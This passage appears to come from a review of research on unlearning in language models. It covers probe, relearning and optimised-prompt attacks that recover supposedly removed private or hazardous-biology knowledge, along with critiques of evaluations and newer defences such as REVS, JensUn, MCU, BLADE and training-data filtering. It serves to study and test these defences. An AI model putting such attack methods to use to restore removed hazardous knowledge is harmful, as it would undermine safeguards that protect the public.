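On TOFU, almost all methods leaked more from hidden states than from the output. On MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles, probes recovered a significant amount of article text even from models that no longer reproduced it. When asked the year of Elton John's stag party, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while a probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. On hazardous biology questions, which the team rewrote as open questions, probes also recovered a good deal from models whose output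 scored almost nothing. RMU, which had resisted the logit lens and simpler probes, did worse than NPO here.

A probe can answer held-out questions correctly for reasons other than surviving knowledge. TOFU's forget set has 400 questions on only 20 authors, so a probe trained on some questions about an author could pick up hints for the rest. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using independent facts. A probe can also learn what a typical answer looks like and guess. *Open-MMUnlearning* counts a probe's success only if it beats a control, but Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run their probes on a model that had never seen the data, so some of the leakage they report may be good guessing.

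Their own method, PARS, trains probes at several layers to recover the forgotten text while training the model to make even the best probes fail. On TOFU, correct answers fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, compared with 15.6% for the next-best method. The forgetting is plainly incomplete, although the paper calls it "perfect". When the team sampled 64 replies to each question, much as Patil's attackers collected 20 candidates, the chance that at least one was right was still 73.7%, down from 84.3% before unlearning. RMU scored 96.7% on this measure, higher than the original model, so the measure probably counts some lucky guesses. After a short round of relearning, PARS and plain NPO both scored 20.4%.

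PARS did better on the news articles. After relearning, its score for reproducing their text was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. For knowledge of their contents, the scores were 45.3 and 50.1. PARS's scores were therefore 35% and 10% lower than SAM's, although Reisizadeh and colleagues claim improvements of 61% and 19%. They did not test PARS on hazardous biology.

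## Can newer methods remove the knowledge?

Models treated with some methods from 2025 and 2026 recover much less of the removed knowledge when retrained than models treated with older methods, but no method has passed every kind of test. The most durable results so far come from models that never read the material. The tests may be unreliable, though, because an attacker who trains or prompts a model with relevant material may be supplying the knowledge that the model appears to recover.

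### Tests that teach

Feng and colleagues tried to catch this happening. They took Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about the benchmark's invented authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about the authors and tested it on other questions from the same set. Its accuracy rose significantly. There was nothing to recover, so the training must have taught the model something, perhaps only what a right answer in TOFU tends to look like. (Feng and colleagues say that the questions concern distinct people. Their set has ten questions per author, however, and the result would be less surprising if some authors appeared in both groups.)

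They make a similar case against optimised prompts. Łucki and colleagues used a 100-token prefix to bring the RMU model back to about 54%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a prefix can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Recording the right letter for 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits, so in principle the prefix itself could contain the answers.

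The search for the prefix used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct way to learn the answers to the rest. That makes it much less likely that the prefix itself supplied the answers. Feng and colleagues challenge this argument with an experiment in which they trained a small Llama model until it had memorised the biology test, tuned a prefix on that model with seven questions, and gave the prefix to the ordinary version. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried answers across, or it may only have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew. Tuning a second prefix on the ordinary model would help to distinguish between these explanations.

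Their most damaging result for the earlier tests is that accuracy depended on the answer format. With the prefix, the RMU model picked the right letter 53.9% of the time, but only 26.3% of its answers were right when they scored the text it wrote. Retraining similarly restored the original accuracy when they scored letters, but not when they scored the wording of the answers, particularly after NPO. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs it to explain things, so accuracy at picking letters may overstate the danger.

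None of this shows that unlearning works. Feng and colleagues conclude that the tests can overstate or understate how well it worked. They also found that relearning takes more examples when the attacker's data are in a different format from the data used for unlearning, so an attack may fail because it used the wrong format.

The objection largely doesn't apply to several kinds of test. The white-box attacks of 2023 neither trained the edited model nor gave it new text, so they could not have taught it anything, though one of their twenty candidate answers could have been right by chance. Retraining on a handful of harmless examples is also fairly safe from the objection. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a run in which five examples from the retain set brought the RMU model back to 62.4%, against 64.4% before unlearning, and they accept it as a sign of weak unlearning. Deeb and Roger's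 test, which retrains on some facts and checks others that do not follow from them, is even harder to dismiss, especially with a control model that never learned the facts. The Phi-1.5 result shows why the control matters even when the facts look unrelated.

Such controls are easy to make for facts about invented authors but very expensive for anything a model learned in its original training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says that evaluations therefore rely on proxies, which do not verify removal.

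### REVS and private data

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov's *REVS* (2024) addressed the problem that Patil and her colleagues had left unsolved in 2023, using an editing method designed for private data. They found 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama-3-8B had memorised in its original training, and also trained it on 200 sentences containing made-up social security numbers.

REVS treats each column of certain weight matrices as a "neuron" that makes some words more likely. To hide a token, it finds layers where the logit lens ranks that token highly, then picks neurons in those layers that are very active on the prompt and make the token more likely. It converts each neuron into a list of scores for the whole vocabulary, lowers the token's score, and converts the list back into weights. The conversion back is only approximate, so REVS repeats the step until the token ranks low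 enough, which for the social security numbers was around 105,000th out of 128,256. REVS does this only for the two rarest tokens in each address or number, since a thief needs the whole sequence.

The combined score is a harmonic mean of up to three percentages:

H = 3 / (1/E + 1/G + 1/S)

E, or efficacy, measures how well the edit hides the token. A token that the model ranks 30th scores 30, and anything beyond 100th place scores 100. E is the higher of the two edited tokens' scores. G is the same measure on prompts that the edit did not use, and is available only for the social security numbers. S is the share of other memorised sequences that the model can still complete. A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component, so a method that badly damages the model can't make up for it by hiding its targets well.

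On the social security numbers, REVS scored 98.9 for efficacy, 89.7 for generalisation and 82.2 for specificity, for a combined score of 89.6. Max-Entropy, the best white-box defence of 2023, scored 5.2, 3.9 and 1.4. Its published combined score is 5.1, but the harmonic mean of those three averages is 2.6. Computing the harmonic mean for each run and then averaging cannot give a higher result, so one of the published figures must be wrong, though REVS scores far higher in either case.

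The table compares REVS with the two 2023 defences. Resistance is a similar harmonic mean over three attacks.

| Model and data | Combined: Max-Entropy | Combined: Head-Projection | Combined: REVS | Resistance: Max-Entropy | Resistance: Head-Projection | Resistance: REVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, social security numbers | 5.1 | 3.0 | 89.6 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, emails | 31.1 | 30.8 | 62.4 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
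| Llama-3-8B, web addresses | 12.8 | 11.3 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 37.8 | 82.8 |
| GPT-J, social security numbers | 19.9 | 43.0 | 81.5 | 43.7 | 84.6 | 99.1 |
| GPT-J, emails | 43.6 | 78.8 | 80.7 | 54.8 | 79.9 | 83.5 |

REVS compares best with the older defences on the social security numbers. On GPT-J's emails, Head-Projection comes within two points of it. On Llama's emails, Max-Entropy resists the attacks about equally well, and REVS leads on the combined score because it does less damage to the other email addresses. Even so, only 66% of those survived REVS, and only 31% of the web addresses. The 2023 defences were also tested outside their original conditions, since Patil and her colleagues had deleted facts one at a time, while Ashuach and colleagues deleted 50 or 100 sequences before testing.

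REVS does little damage to general ability. Llama's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than half a point. The largest loss was in school mathematics, where the score fell from 47.8% to 44.2% after REVS deleted the social security numbers. The team attributes this drop partly to the targets being numbers.

The resistance scores are weaker evidence than they look. Two of the three attacks read the hidden states with the logit lens, which REVS also uses to decide when a token is hidden well enough. The third, a version of the probability-delta attack, barely works even on the unedited Llama, which recites the numbers on request but scores 96.8 out of 100 for resisting the attack. Ashuach and colleagues did not test relearning, and they list probes as future work. REVS may have removed the numbers, or it may have left them in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect.

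### Retraining on part of what was lost

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) did test relearning in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set and to keep its old answers to other questions. This is a surprising approach, because training a model to decline is a standard example of suppressing knowledge rather than removing it.

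JensUn differs from ordinary refusal training in how hard it pushes at the start. Let q be the probability that the model already gives to the next word of the refusal. With the usual loss, the total push on the model's word scores is 2(1 − q). With JensUn's loss, which uses a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the push is

q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

If q is 0.001, the usual push is about 2 and JensUn's is about 0.007. The part of the training that protects other knowledge has no push at first, because the model hasn't changed yet. The usual loss therefore damages the model before the protective part can counteract it, while JensUn's two pushes grow together and training can go on for longer.

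The team tested this on 100 open questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the "Cod Wars" between Britain and Iceland. They counted an answer as forgotten only if the model failed on the question and on 15 paraphrases of it, both with and without solved examples before the question. This test is close to the 2023 rephrasing attack. For one method, asking each question only once would have understated what the model still knew by 43 points. The original three-billion-weight Llama answered 76% of the questions. After JensUn it answered none, and a judge model rated its general replies almost as good as before.

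The team then tested attackers who had the model's weights and retrained it on different sets of questions. Retraining on 200 general-knowledge questions brought accuracy back to 3%. Retraining on the 400 questions in the retain set, which cover neighbouring topics, brought it to 23%. When the team doubled unlearning from 200 to 400 steps, retraining on the retain set recovered only 3% for JensUn, compared with 23% for RMU and about 50% for two other methods. Longer unlearning hardly helped the other methods. The mathematics above explains why JensUn does little damage, but not why its effects last.

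A stronger attacker also had the forget-set questions and answers for two of the five topics. Retraining on these recovered 3 of the 60 answers on the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model knew these topics about as well as the rest, it could have answered around 46 of the 60. Retraining on half of the Salem questions recovered one of the other ten answers. Because the attackers never trained on the tested answers, and dates and names are hard to guess, some of the nine probably came from knowledge that JensUn had not removed. Nine is still far fewer than results from older methods would suggest.

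Storing the weights at lower precision had restored knowledge after some earlier methods, but it recovered nothing here. A natural next test would be to train a probe on the hidden states, since a model that has learned to say "No idea" could still contain the answer. Removing more information may also be harder. On a separate benchmark about famous people, raising the number of people to be forgotten from 10 to 20 increased the share of questions the model could still answer from 6.1% to 16.9%.

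### Changing the directions that retraining misses

Xiao and colleagues, who trace the fragility of unlearning to the few directions in which hidden states vary most, have also built a method on that explanation. They call these directions, which carry shared features such as topic and sentence structure, the dominant components, and the many others the minor components. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along direction k that an attacker undoes in T steps is roughly

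1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose that one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has undone 99% of the change along the first, only about 4.5% of the change along the second has gone.

More steps would eventually close that gap, so Xiao and colleagues add a second argument. The updates from different training examples add up along a dominant direction but mostly cancel along a minor one. Retraining on some of the forgotten texts therefore gives the attacker little information about the minor components of the others.

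Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) uses this by subtracting the average hidden state and the top components before computing the unlearning loss, so training mainly changes what is left. The team used Deeb and Roger's test, in which the attacker has the weights and 80% of the forget set. Guessing scores 25%. MCU barely helps on its own. On cybersecurity questions, it lowered the RMU model's accuracy after retraining from 54.6% to 53.9%. It works much better when added to CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. With CIR and a third method that disrupts hidden states, but without MCU, accuracy after retraining was 37.2% on cybersecurity, 29.7% on biology and 39.4% on dates of events. Adding MCU lowered these to 31.6%, 26.4% and 30.9%, with little loss of general knowledge.

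These are among the best results against relearning, but most of the improvement comes from CIR rather than MCU. On cybersecurity, CIR combined with SAM did better, at 28.5%. The biology test set is also tiny, at about 29 questions (a fifth of 144), so MCU's gain there is worth roughly one question. The team also chose how many components to subtract partly based on accuracy after retraining, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is.

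Xiao and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker, who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's hidden states. Accuracy on the held-out questions reached only 28.7% for cybersecurity and 28.0% for biology. Anyone who has the original model could get the answers from it directly, so this is more useful as a test of what the unlearned weights contain than as an example of a real threat. They leave jailbreaks and lower-precision weights to future work.

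### Good scores before relearning

A method can do very well on standard benchmarks without getting this far. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) makes a model's predictions on the forget set more uncertain, up to a fixed limit, and repairs the model's other knowledge before each such step. In a test with repeated deletion requests on news articles, its score was stable after four rounds, while its strongest competitor's had collapsed after two. It also did well against rephrased questions, jailbreaks and optimised prompts on TOFU.

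BLADE makes the right answers on TOFU less likely than they would be if the model had never been trained on the forgotten authors. On the smallest forget set, it scored 0.808, compared with 0.655 for a model retrained without those authors. The retrained model still gave the right answers an average probability of 0.166, because some facts about an author are easy to guess, while BLADE gave them 0.002. This gap means the BLADE model has learned to avoid the answers, and an attacker could use that avoidance to work out what to look for.

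BLADE's design also suggests that it suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains small add-on matrices. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list as an advantage that a developer can switch these matrices off to restore the original model, but anyone else who gets the weights and the matrices separately can do the same.

They report that BLADE degrades when an attacker has the weights and retrains on the original forget data. This attacker is stronger than the ones JensUn and MCU were tested against, and Feng and colleagues' objection applies, since training on the deleted text would teach it to any model. The frozen weights are better evidence that the knowledge is still there. Their explanation is that BLADE changes the model just enough to remove token-level traces, with no safety margin.

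*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness, and lists guarantees of forgetting as an open problem.

### Leaving the material out of training

In 2023, Patil and her colleagues judged editing a model more promising than changing its training data. For dangerous knowledge, that judgment now looks poor. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of a training set and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. The filtered models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. They did more than ten times better than the defences applied after training that the team tested, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

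The objection that retraining teaches a model knowledge instead of recovering it supports the case for filtering. An attacker who retrains a filtered model on 300 million tokens of biology has to supply the knowledge, which is what a defender wants. With RMU, a few harmless examples were enough to recover the knowledge because it was still in the model.

Filtering has limits too. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. A filter also has to recognise what to remove. That is feasible for a topic like biological threats, but harder for phone numbers, because one person's looks much like another's and developers don't know in advance who will object. Missing a single copy may be enough for a model to learn the information, since language models can memorise text that appears only once in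 their training data, as Ashuach and colleagues note.

Most importantly, filtering happens before training, so it can't help someone like the woman who asked a company to delete her work address unless the company trains the model again for each request. Editing takes little enough computation to repeat each time, so the 2023 bet on editing still makes sense for requests like hers. But no one has yet shown that an edit like REVS would survive retraining, so the company could honestly promise her only that the address is hard to find.
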